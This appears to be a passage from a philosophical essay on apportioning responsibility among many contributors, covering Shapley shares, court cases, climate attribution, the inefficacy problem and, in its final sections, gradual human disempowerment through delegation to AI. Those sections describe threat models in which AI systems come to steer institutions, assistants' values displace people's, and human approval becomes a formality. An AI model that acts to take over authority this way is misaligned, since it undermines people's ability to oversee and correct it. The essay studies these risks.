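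Trying to keep one's own share small can make the outcome worse. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, criticizes Braham and van Hees for asking agents to minimize the probability that they cause a bad outcome. He thinks agents should first minimize the probability that the outcome happens at all. An agency that cared only about its own share might refuse to buy a fairly safe AI system even if it knew that another agency would then buy a dangerous one.

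### Who counts as one contributor?

Braham and van Hees describe three firms that each dump a different toxin into a river. Each toxin alone is enough to kill all the fish, and each firm has a third of the causation. If one firm then buys another's business and dumps both toxins, counting firms gives the two remaining firms half each, although the river contains the same toxins as before. Braham and van Hees therefore prefer to count acts, which gives the larger firm two-thirds.

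When contributors release different amounts of the same substance, Braham and van Hees divide the substance into equal units and count the units. The lake has ten units with equal shares, so the mill's share falls from 60 per cent to 50. The mill's Shapley share would also fall, from two-thirds to 50 per cent. Both measures then match the proportional rule, and the threshold no longer affects the shares.

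Halpern's example of two voters raises the same problem. One controls 8 votes and the other 3, and both support the winner. If the larger voter cannot split the 8 votes, the smaller voter is not a cause of the win. If the larger voter can split them, the smaller voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and this would be the same if the smaller voter had 1 vote and the larger had 1,000. Halpern suggests using instead the fraction of possible changes that would make the smaller voter decisive. Three of the eight ways of moving the larger voter's votes would do so, which gives 3/8.

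Counting units seems right for waste, because a litre does the same damage whoever releases it, but it is less suitable for decisions. Suppose one ministry decides for four of the ten agencies, and the other six decide for themselves. The ministry's share of the loss is 40 per cent if we count agencies, but its Shapley share is 4/7, or 57 per cent, if we count decision-makers, because its four agencies always act together. The second figure better reflects the ministry's power, although the same ten agencies have delegated the same authority in both calculations.

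### Successive injuries and a warming planet

Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that this kind of game theory can help courts divide damages, particularly when one wrong follows another. Suppose a careless driver does $60,000 of harm to a pedestrian, and negligent hospital treatment then adds $40,000. The driver alone would have caused $60,000 of harm and the hospital alone none, since without the accident there would have been no patient. Averaging the harm each party adds over the two possible orders assigns $80,000 to the driver and $20,000 to the hospital, so the driver pays for the first injury and half of the second.

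The removal rule would charge the driver $100,000 and the hospital $40,000, for a total $40,000 greater than the loss. The Shapley division avoids this by splitting the second injury equally, which is sensible if both wrongs were necessary for that injury and equally serious. If the hospital's conduct was much worse, a court could use unequal weights, but it would have to base them on a judgment about fault.

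The method also requires a lot of information, because someone has to estimate the harm that every possible group of wrongdoers would have caused without the others. Two wrongdoers form only three groups, but the 40 companies that Timothy Bostic's family sued over asbestos form more than a trillion. The groups don't have to be estimated separately if a simple rule, such as total dose, determines the harm.

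Governments faced a similar problem with climate change. In 1997, during the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, Brazil proposed that each developed country's cuts in emissions should depend on how much it had contributed to global warming. Governments did not adopt the Brazilian Proposal, but it led scientists to work out how to calculate such contributions. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of Formalisms for Attributing Responsibility for Climate Change*, examined rules for dividing effects that do not rise in proportion to emissions.

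The heat that carbon dioxide traps depends roughly on the logarithm of its concentration, so each extra tonne traps slightly less than the one before. Suppose two countries each add 70 parts per million to an original 280, bringing the total to 420. Removing either country's emissions would reduce the extra trapped heat by 45 per cent, so the two shares add up to only 90 per cent. We could scale both shares up to 50 per cent, or assign each country the effect its emissions had when it made them. Under the second method, if one country emitted all of its carbon dioxide before the other began, the first country's share is 55 per cent and the second's is 45.

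The early emitter can object to paying more for the same quantity of the same gas. The later emitter can reply that its emissions did less because the air already contained the other country's. Better climate models would make these figures more accurate but would not determine which rule is fair. The Shapley value here assigns each country 50 per cent, regardless of when it emitted.

### One offender among thousands

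In *Paroline v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated each person who possessed images of the victim's abuse as a cause of her suffering, and also had to decide how much one of them owed. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed the victim, known in court as Amy. She asked for nearly $3.4 million for lost income and treatment costs. A federal statute required courts to order offenders to pay "the full amount of the victim's losses".

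The trial judge awarded nothing, because nobody had proved which losses Paroline had caused. An appeal court held him liable for the whole sum. The Supreme Court rejected both results by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted that Amy's losses would have been much the same without Paroline, but reasoned that excusing him on that ground would excuse every other offender too. Kennedy also reasoned that making Paroline pay everything would be far out of proportion to his part in the harm, and that he might have no way to recover money from the others.

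The majority told trial judges to set an amount that reflected the offender's relative role and was neither severe nor token. Judges could start from the victim's total losses and consider how many offenders courts had convicted, how many more they were likely to convict, and roughly how many there were altogether. They could also consider how many images the offender had and whether the offender had distributed or helped produce them. Kennedy described these as rough guideposts and declined to offer a formula.

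The size of an equal share depends heavily on who is counted. If $3.4 million were divided equally, each share would be $17,000 among 200 convicted offenders, but $68 among 50,000 people who had seen the images. The first figure depends on how many offenders the police catch, which has nothing to do with how much harm Paroline did.

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, dissented because he thought any such amount would be arbitrary. In his view, the statute required proof of the losses Paroline had caused, and since nobody could provide it, Amy should receive nothing until Congress changed the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting separately, would have held Paroline liable for the full amount, as the statute provided, and let him pay in instalments he could afford. Roberts was right that the facts do not determine a figure, but awarding nothing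 is also a choice about who bears the loss, because it leaves the whole loss with the victim.

Congress responded in 2018 with the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act. The act kept the majority's idea of a relative role but set a minimum of $3,000 for each offender and barred victims from recovering more than their total losses. Victims can instead choose a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, from a fund that convicted offenders pay into.

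With losses of $3.4 million, an equal share falls below $3,000 once there are more than 1,133 offenders. When images have spread that widely, caught offenders in effect pay part of the uncaught offenders' shares.

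## Whether a tiny contribution makes a difference

A court divides a loss after people have acted. When someone is still deciding whether to act, and the harm will be just as bad either way, it is hard to see what reason they have not to go ahead. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem. It is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because they object to the combined result of many acts but cannot point to one act that made it worse.

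### Stolen beans and harmless torturers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover published a well-known example in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred baked beans, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits return, and each "takes one bean from each plate" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). Each bandit still eats a hundred beans and every villager still goes hungry, but no villager could notice the loss of the one bean that any particular bandit took.

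Glover did not think this excused the bandits. According to the Pomona College course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the example persuaded him of a principle of divisibility, on which we should count a harm too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable harm rather than as zero. One bean is a hundredth of a lunch, so a bandit who takes one from each of a hundred plates has done a whole lunch's worth of harm.

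The bean case is easier because every plate does hold one bean fewer. Derek Parfit gives a harder example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers used to torture one victim, turning up the current on a machine by a thousand small steps until the pain was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up all thousand victims' machines by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, because nobody can feel a single step.

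Parfit gave two answers. The first was that a harm can be real even if it is too small to perceive, which treats the steps like Glover's beans. The second was that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In a sentence that the New Statesman quotes, Parfit wrote that if the effects of each torturer's act don't explain why it is wrong, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do".

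In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) doubts that pain can be imperceptible, since what is bad about pain is how it feels. He also wants to avoid appealing to groups. He argues instead that each contributing act might make a difference, and that this possibility is enough to condemn it.

### Orders of 25 chickens

Kagan's main example is a shopper who is thinking of buying a chicken from a supermarket butcher. He assumes that a chicken suffers more on a factory farm than the shopper enjoys eating it. His argument has four premises:

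1. The harm arrives in steps, so that at certain totals one more act makes things worse.
2. If it takes *T* acts to trigger a step, the step is about *T* times as large as the average harm per act.
3. People do not know how close the total is to a step, so each act has about a 1 in *T* chance of triggering one.
4. When people do not know what an act will do, they should judge it by its expected effect, which is the size of each possible effect multiplied by its probability.

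The expected harm of one act is then:

(1/*T*) × *T* units of harm = 1 unit of harm

Suppose the butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Kagan points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have spared 25 chickens by not buying. If 67 people do, none of them could have, not even the person who bought the 50th, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead. A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size is a multiple of 25, so the expected harm of buying a chicken is one chicken's suffering.

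The result is the same for much larger steps. Alastair Norcross supposes, in a 2004 passage quoted by Kagan's critic Mark Budolfson, that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken. If each of them used to eat 25 chickens a year, farms would then raise 250,000 fewer a year. One person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group, so the expected saving is 25 chickens a year, the number that person used to eat.

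A shopper's choices over several years are also more likely to make a difference than a single purchase. If each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference, the chance that 100 purchases on different days all make no difference is under 2 per cent.

An equal share of the harm would also be one chicken per purchase, but Kagan rejects shares as a guide to action. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. Each person's equal share and Shapley share are both five lives. A potential fifth rescuer who cared about shares would join the group rather than save someone else, so one more person would die.

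Unlike a share, the expected effect also depends on what the shopper knows. Kagan imagines a shopper who is given proof that the butcher orders in 25s and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The expected harm of a 67th purchase is then zero, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists could not object to it unless it encouraged other people to eat chicken. An agency would be in the same position if it knew that the other nine would delegate to AI regardless of its own choice.

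### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know enough to make the third premise false, even without such a phone call. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

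One purchase could therefore lead to 5,000 more shirts. For the expected effect to be one shirt, the chance that Richard sells exactly 18,001 would have to be 1 in 5,000. Anyone who has seen his sales record knows the chance is far smaller.

The possibility of an unexpected rise in demand barely increases the expected effect of a purchase. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the shirts become fashionable, in which case sales are equally likely to be any number up to 50,000. The chance of selling exactly 18,001 because of such a craze is then 1 in 50 million, which adds only a ten-thousandth of a shirt to the expected effect.

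Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers. Some meat always goes out of date in shops and warehouses and ends up as dog food or animal feed, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand. The slack can be smaller than Richard's surplus, as long as it is reliable. Ranchers also respond only weakly to the price of beef. Those who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, and those who lease grazing from the government raise as many as their permits allow. Even if one purchase moved the price at the feedlot by a cent, it would barely change the number of cattle.

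A purchase can still have an effect when the seller wastes some stock. Suppose a butcher orders whatever he sold last week plus 5 per cent. He always throws some chickens away, yet each extra sale raises his next order by 1.05 chickens. If he can only order whole crates, an extra sale usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally raises it by a crate, as in Kagan's example. One more T-shirt sale makes no difference because Richard prints the same number across a wide range of sales, not because he burns the surplus.

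Large changes in demand are easier to observe than small ones, and they also tell us something about small ones. Let *H*(*n*) be the harm when *n* people act. Then:

*H*(*n*) − *H*(0) = [*H*(1) − *H*(0)] + [*H*(2) − *H*(1)] + … + [*H*(*n*) − *H*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that farms would raise 6,000 fewer chickens if shoppers bought 10,000 fewer. If the shoppers cut back by one chicken at a time, the 10,000 effects must add up to 6,000, for an average of 0.6 of a chicken. A shopper can expect a much smaller effect only with evidence that their purchase matters less than average. Richard's customers have that evidence, but most people in a supermarket do not know how close the shop, its supplier and the farm are to changing their orders. Budolfson's point about the ranchers is instead a reason to think that 6,000 is too high, and it would apply to a large boycott as much as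 to one shopper.

Information can also make the chance of being decisive higher than Kagan's argument assumes. Budolfson compares buffers with elections, in which one vote will almost certainly not matter if a candidate has a reliable lead. But suppose a million people vote and the polls suggest that a candidate's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent. That range contains about 100,000 possible totals, so the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly 1 in 100,000, which is ten times one in a million. If the polls instead put the candidate between 52 and 62 per cent, the chance is practically zero.

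Budolfson is therefore right that nobody can work out the chance of triggering a harm just by counting the people involved. But his T-shirt example is unusual, because the customers know where the threshold is and that sales are far from it. Norcross has replied that objections like Budolfson's, about the complexity of causal mechanisms, do not defeat the argument from expected effects.

In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell asks how many people it would take to overcome a buffer. If a seller normally sells 15,000 shirts, a thousand extra customers would have no effect even if they acted together. They would have no more reason to stay away as a group than each has alone, so for Chappell there is no real conflict between what is right for the individual and for the group. This seems correct for people considering a change from what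 they do now. It is less convincing for the millions who already buy chicken, because together they keep the farms in business, yet each can still argue that the buffer makes their own purchase irrelevant.

Buffers matter less for climate change. Broome (2019) argues in *Against Denialism* that one person's greenhouse gas emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. Oceans and plants absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but they do not keep the amount in the atmosphere constant until emissions pass some distant limit.

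### Harms without a trigger

The expected-effect argument also works only if the harm has a trigger, and in Parfit's case of the torturers it seems to have none. Kagan changes the case so that 1,000 people each control one switch on a machine attached to a single victim. He argues that at least one switch must make a difference to how the victim feels.

With no switches on, the victim says that he is not in pain. If no single switch changes how he feels, he must give the same answer with one switch on, with two on, and so on up to 1,000. But with 1,000 switches on, he is in agony and says so. At least one switch must therefore have changed how he felt.

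The change could be slight. The victim might report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. Or he might feel no difference between 66 and 67 switches when he compares them directly, but find that 66 feel just like none while 67 do not. Kagan concludes that every case of this kind has triggers, though some have many small ones rather than a few large ones. If he is right, the torturers are in the same position as people who buy chickens.

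This argument relies heavily on the victim's reports. They could change from one setting to the next because he is unsure how to use the word "pain", even if he feels no different. Kagan answers that these are immediate and spontaneous reports of experience, so a difference in the reports shows a difference in the experience. That is plausible for most reports, but harder to accept when only one answer in a hundred differs.

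Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that some harms have no precise starting point. Chappell's *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes an example Nefsky takes from Kagan, in which everyone in a fishing village catches one fish too many and the fish population can no longer replenish itself. Kagan assumes that some particular fish was one too many. Nefsky thinks there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that cannot.

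Nefsky's second example is a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, and somewhere near 1,000 volts the reading jumps from 0 to 1. The exact moment of the jump probably depends on mechanical or environmental factors, such as a change in temperature, so she denies that the reading would have stayed at 0 without the last billionth of a volt.

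Chappell thinks the fishing example rests on confusing a vague word with a vague fact. The word "healthy" has no exact boundary, but the number of offspring the fish have is definite. As the population declines, each extra fish caught, or every few, makes the population's prospects a little worse, which is an ordinary harm that comes in degrees.

In the meter example, Chappell agrees that the last increase may not have mattered. But with the temperature and everything else held fixed, there must have been some lowest voltage at which the reading would have jumped. The increase that reached that voltage made the difference, even if it came before the last one.

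These replies work well for precise quantities, such as fish and voltages, but less well if the thing that matters is itself vague. A commenter on Chappell's post gave the example of two people with equal claims to millions of gallons of water, one of whom receives a single drop more than the other. It is hard to believe that this is unfair. Perhaps only rough equality matters, and no single drop could turn a roughly equal division into an unequal one. Chappell admitted that this case was more compelling, but suggested that each drop might make the division very slightly less fair.

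Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion was false. Howard Nye argues that the expected-effect approach can still work even if there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful. Decision theorists already have methods for imprecise probabilities and partly random processes, and he thinks consequentialists can use them here.

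In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden gives another reason to doubt that every harm has a trigger. Two outcomes are on a par if neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Careers in music and law might be on a par for someone who cannot choose between them and would still be undecided if the law job paid an extra $100 a year. In a long series of outcomes, each could be on a par with the one before even though the last was clearly worse than the first. No single step would then have made things worse. Hedden also shows that expected values cannot settle some cases involving infinities. But he thinks consequentialists can still generally forbid people from failing to do their part.

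### Reasons that do not require a difference

Parfit's principle about sets of acts would condemn the torturers even if no single act made a difference. Petersson says in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms. Petersson also denies that it is obvious, as some people think, that an act can be wrong because of its effects only if that particular act had bad effects.

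The principle needs a rule for deciding which acts belong to the set, as the group version of the but-for test does. It also treats a torturer who joins 999 others in giving each of a thousand people an undetectable shock as no better than one who puts a single victim in agony. The philosopher Jeff McMahan expressed doubts about this in the New Statesman.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that assessing risks by their probabilities was a better way to deal with supposedly imperceptible effects. In his book, Parfit had called it a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together, but he soon gave up this appeal to sets. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to those effects.

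The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed in 1987 that we should judge a group's action separately from the actions of its members. Suppose heavy traffic is moving too fast. Everyone would be safer if all the drivers slowed down, but a driver who slowed down alone would cause a crash. The group is acting wrongly, although each driver is right to keep up with the rest. The example also counts against deciding how to act by asking "what if everyone did that?", because a driver who reasoned that way would slow down and cause the crash.

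Jackson's view lets us condemn what the torturers do together, but a torturer deciding whether to press the button wants to know what one person should do. Kagan objects, "I am not the group." It is unclear whether each member inherits the group's duties, or what happens when these conflict with the member's own. Baum's *Doing Wrong with Others* (2025) proposes a "multi-agent consequentialism" to solve this problem.

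Nefsky's own solution, published in 2017, is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. One of her main examples comes from Parfit. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water. They can pour it into a cart that will share the water equally among the wounded. One pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, which he will not notice, but a thousand pints give each man a full pint.

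On Nefsky's account, pouring in a pint can help as long as the men might still go thirsty partly because too few people poured. If so, the pint is not superfluous, even if no single pint makes the difference between thirst and relief. If the cart were already certain to carry enough water, another pint would be superfluous and would not help.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks many voters already believe that a vote can help a candidate win without deciding the election. Someone who votes for Hillary Clinton may feel that she is making real progress towards Clinton's victory, even though she doesn't imagine that her vote will be decisive. If a friend points out that it almost certainly won't be, she may start talking about her duty as a citizen instead. Nefsky thinks the voter was right to see her vote as progress towards the victory.

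Helping and expected effects usually support the same choices. While it is uncertain whether enough people will pour, one more pint normally has some chance of mattering, unless relief from thirst has no trigger. When enough water is certain to arrive anyway, neither account gives anyone a reason to add more. Nefsky's account therefore matters most in cases without a trigger. On that account, the 67th chicken purchase would not have been wrong after the phone call from New Haven, because the second crate was already certain.

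In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account has unacceptable results in some cases, which suggests that we may never have a reason to help in her sense. He adds that if we do sometimes have a reason to act when we cannot make a difference, it is not the one she identifies. Someone in the desert could agree that pouring in a pint would be part of what relieves the men's thirst, and still ask why that is a reason to pour it if every man would feel the same without it. Nefsky can reply that the whole purpose of pouring is to relieve the men, and that the pint contributes to this. But her reply assumes that contributing to a good result is worthwhile even when it doesn't change the result, which people who press the inefficacy problem deny.

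## Gradual disempowerment and what counts as a step

An office considering letting an AI system settle benefit claims has the same excuse as a shopper buying one chicken, which is that its choice will probably make no difference. It has a second excuse if another organisation would hand the same kind of work to AI anyway. Whether either excuse is good depends on how people would lose influence and on what counts as one act of delegation.

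### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because institutions cannot run without them. An employer has to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Songs and customs spread only if people take them up.

AI that does the same work more cheaply removes this dependence, and competition makes the AI hard to refuse. A firm that keeps its staff while its rivals automate may lose its customers, and a government that keeps its human analysts may fear falling behind other governments. Each replacement of people with AI can therefore be sensible by itself.

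People who lose influence in one domain can normally use their influence in another to win it back. For example, workers who lose their wages can vote for a tax on the companies that replaced them. But their votes have less effect if those companies pay for the campaigns, AI-generated content shapes what voters believe, and AI systems draft the laws. The danger is that all these means of correction weaken together. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarizes the political result as an effective state governed by AI, with no mechanisms for democratic participation.

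People might also lose influence while still appearing to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that human workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects the assistants' values more than the people's, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person still signs it.

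There is also no agreed description of the end state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The third could happen even if people were rich and comfortable.

Some critics doubt that humans have much control to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls the argument one of the smarter ones but asks when humans were ever in control. This is a fair objection to the idea that people now steer their societies deliberately, but Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that institutions respond to people more than they would if they didn't need people. Groups have also lost relative power without disaster, as the aristocracy did during the industrial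 revolution. However, aristocrats lost influence to other people, in societies that still depended on human cooperation.

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment extrapolate current trends and include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how societies used them. The largest disruption might come from people's reactions to the approach of very powerful AI, rather than from the AI itself.

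This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly, but a weaker reason to think people would stop it. Jedlička does not estimate how early opposition would arise or how often it would succeed. Conflict can also speed up adoption of a technology. One of Jedlička's own examples is the Manhattan Project, whose success encouraged the American government to spend more on military science.

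### Collapses and avalanches

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different gradual route to catastrophe, in which small disruptions accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated media and surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

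The disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require such a crash, since people could lose influence while the electricity stayed on and the economy grew. Jedlička criticizes both accounts for ignoring feedback that would slow the process. This is not quite fair to Kasirzadeh, because her diagram includes local recoveries, and she expects society's ability to correct itself to weaken as the damage builds up. In her account, however, citizens' resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance.

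The cyberattack may be a but-for cause of the collapse, but if society had become so fragile that a modest shock could destroy it, another shock would probably have done so before long. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. The comparison fits the growing fragility better than the collapse, because each tonne emitted adds to warming, while the collapse she describes needs a trigger. She leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other research.

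Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. People who worry about AI misuse want to change a malicious user's behaviour, and people who worry about accidents want to make an engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which assumes that changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the risk basically unchanged.

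One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Their decision was a but-for cause of the death. But the engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit, and other engineers under that pressure might well have done the same.

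The structural perspective is useful for finding such pressures, but its starting assumption is not evidence that a particular decision made no difference. Even if almost anyone could trigger the harm once the pressures are strong, each decision that adds to them while they are still building may matter.

### Why no single delegation seems to matter

The argument that nobody's delegation matters has three premises:

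1. Many actors are delegating, and together they will hand over more than enough authority for people to lose control.
2. The loss depends on how much authority they hand over in total, whoever does it.
3. If one actor refrains, another will delegate in its place.

The conclusion is that no single delegation is decisive. The first two premises are enough to establish this, as they are for the ten agencies. The second and third premises are also enough, even if the total only just reaches the threshold, because a replacement keeps the total the same.

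Surplus and replacement differ in what a group can achieve by refraining. If there is only a surplus, five of the ten agencies can preserve human control by refraining together. If five other agencies would then delegate in their place, people keep control only if enough of the possible replacements refrain too.

The first premise is hard to check because nobody knows how much delegation is too much. It also requires that the important decisions be spread over many actors. If all ten agencies used a model from the same developer, that developer's decision to sell it was a but-for cause of the loss, unless the agencies could have bought a similar model elsewhere.

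The second premise doesn't account for what kind of authority people hand over. Suppose one of the ten agencies is an audit office that can order the other nine to take back the authority they handed over. As long as the audit office's officials keep the final say, people can still reverse the other nine delegations. A lasting loss therefore requires the audit office to hand over its authority too, even though the other nine delegations exceed the threshold without it.

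The third premise is most plausible for companies in competitive markets and for rival armies. If a bank refuses to automate its lending decisions, customers can go to a bank that has automated them. A tax office has no competitor, so if its officials keep the final say over tax disputes, no other agency can let an AI system settle them. Another agency may hand over its own powers, but it would probably have done so anyway. A minister could replace the officials who refused, so a legal monopoly protects a refusal only while the refusal has political support.

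Even in a market, replacement is rarely perfect. Suppose a company declines to automate a million insurance claims a year, and its rivals automate 700,000 of them. Because of its refusal, people still handle the other 300,000. If the rivals eventually take all million but need a year to do so, the refusal delays full automation by a year, which is valuable if a legislature uses the time. Replacement can also make things worse if the rivals' system is less reliable than the one the company would have used.

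Other actors may copy a refusal instead of exploiting it. If one of the ten agencies refuses and persuades four others to do the same, only five delegate and people keep control. The first refusal is then decisive under the but-for test, because the reactions it causes are part of its effect.

A belief in replacement can also be self-fulfilling. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. In the same way, ten agencies might all delegate because each expects the other nine to. Each agency's prediction would be correct, but that would not show that refusing was pointless, because the others might have changed their plans if they had seen one agency refuse.

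Finally, the argument assumes that each delegation is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment therefore becomes permanent only if people hand over authority and then lose every realistic way of taking it back. Even a reversible delegation can contribute to permanent disempowerment, for instance if an agency dismisses the officials who know how to do the work.

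The argument is strongest for a small company in a competitive market whose choices nobody copies. It is much weaker for armies, courts and large developers, and their delegations probably matter most.

### If others do it first

Military planners already reason about replacement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Two countries that both follow this rule won't start as long as each can see what the other is doing, but both may start if each suspects that the other already has.

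AI developers have used similar reasoning in the frameworks that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer had released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI first had to confirm the release, announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to stay more protective than the other developer. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards in such a situation because doing so would add little to the risk. It also promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

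These clauses concerned severe harms, such as help with making biological weapons, rather than gradual disempowerment. They were also narrower than the claim that someone else would have done it anyway, because they applied only after a rival had acted, so the first developer to release an unsafe system could not use them.

How much risk a second dangerous system adds depends on the first. The second may add very little if anyone can already use an equally capable model for free, but it could add a great deal if the first is expensive or unreliable. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the other developer should stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others may relax theirs.

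An agreement that covers the likely replacements would weaken the excuse for everyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that coordinated changes in behaviour are often the most effective policy in such situations, and sometimes the only one. Coordination requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Delegated authority has no obvious unit of measurement, whereas governments could measure those chemicals in tonnes.

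### What counts as a step?

Suppose a legislature permits automated decisions about benefits, a developer releases a model that can make them, and an office buys it. A manager then lets the model decide claims without an official's approval. Strictly, only the manager's permission is a delegation step, because until then officials decided every claim. But the manager could not have given that permission without the law, the release and the purchase.

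Each of the four decisions may be a but-for cause of the same transfer of authority. A risk analyst who counted a separate transfer for each decision would therefore count the same authority four times, much as a court could count the same tonne of carbon dioxide against both a mining company and a power company.

Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People therefore choose once when they create a technology and again when they adopt it. One model release can make adoption possible for thousands of offices, so preventing it could do far more than preventing one office's purchase, unless a similar model is already available.

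Authority sometimes shifts without anyone deciding that it should. Officials who must approve each of a model's recommendations may gradually stop checking them, and a register of purchases and permissions would not show this change. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, approval becomes largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might cede their authority before they notice such subtle losses of control, and suggests that long-term studies might detect the losses earlier.

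The number of steps also depends on how decisions are grouped. In every row of this table, all ten agencies hand over all their authority, and people lose control if at least six agencies' worth is gone:

| Who decides | Steps | Steps that pass the but-for test |
|---|---|---|
| One law covers all ten agencies | 1 | 1 |
| Two ministries decide for five agencies each | 2 | 2 |
| Three ministries decide for four, three and three agencies | 3 | 0 |
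| Each agency decides for itself | 10 | 0 |
| Each agency hands over its authority in four equal stages | 40 | 0 |

When two ministries control five agencies each, both ministries are decisive, because neither controls the required six without the other. When three ministries share the same agencies, any two control at least six, so none is decisive. The two cases differ only in who makes the decisions and how many each ministry makes.

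Time has a similar effect. If each agency's delegation lapses after a year unless the agency renews it, the ten agencies make 100 decisions in ten years. Annual renewal is probably a good safeguard because it gives officials regular chances to stop, but it also makes each decision look less important.

What should count as one step depends on which decision the person assessing the risk can change. An office can change its own contract and a legislature can change the law, so each should ask what would happen if it made that decision differently. Problems arise when someone compares steps of different sizes or treats a low risk per step as reassuring. If a regulator reviewed only large delegations, a supplier could avoid review by splitting one contract into twenty smaller ones.

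### Gradual decline and the point of no return

Human influence might fall a little with each delegation, while the loss becomes permanent only at a particular point. Suppose each of the ten agencies holds a tenth of the government's authority, they delegate one after another, and the sixth delegation makes the loss permanent. Each agency is a but-for cause of the loss of its own tenth. The eighth agency removed another tenth of the government's authority from human control, although the loss was already permanent by then.

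The argument from surplus therefore applies only to the permanence of the loss. An agency cannot use it to show that its delegation did no harm, unless human influence matters only as a way to avoid the point of no return.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe effective human agency at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1, and treat the permanent loss of that agency as a separate event. A low score does not prove that the loss is permanent, and neither does a failure to recover by a particular date.

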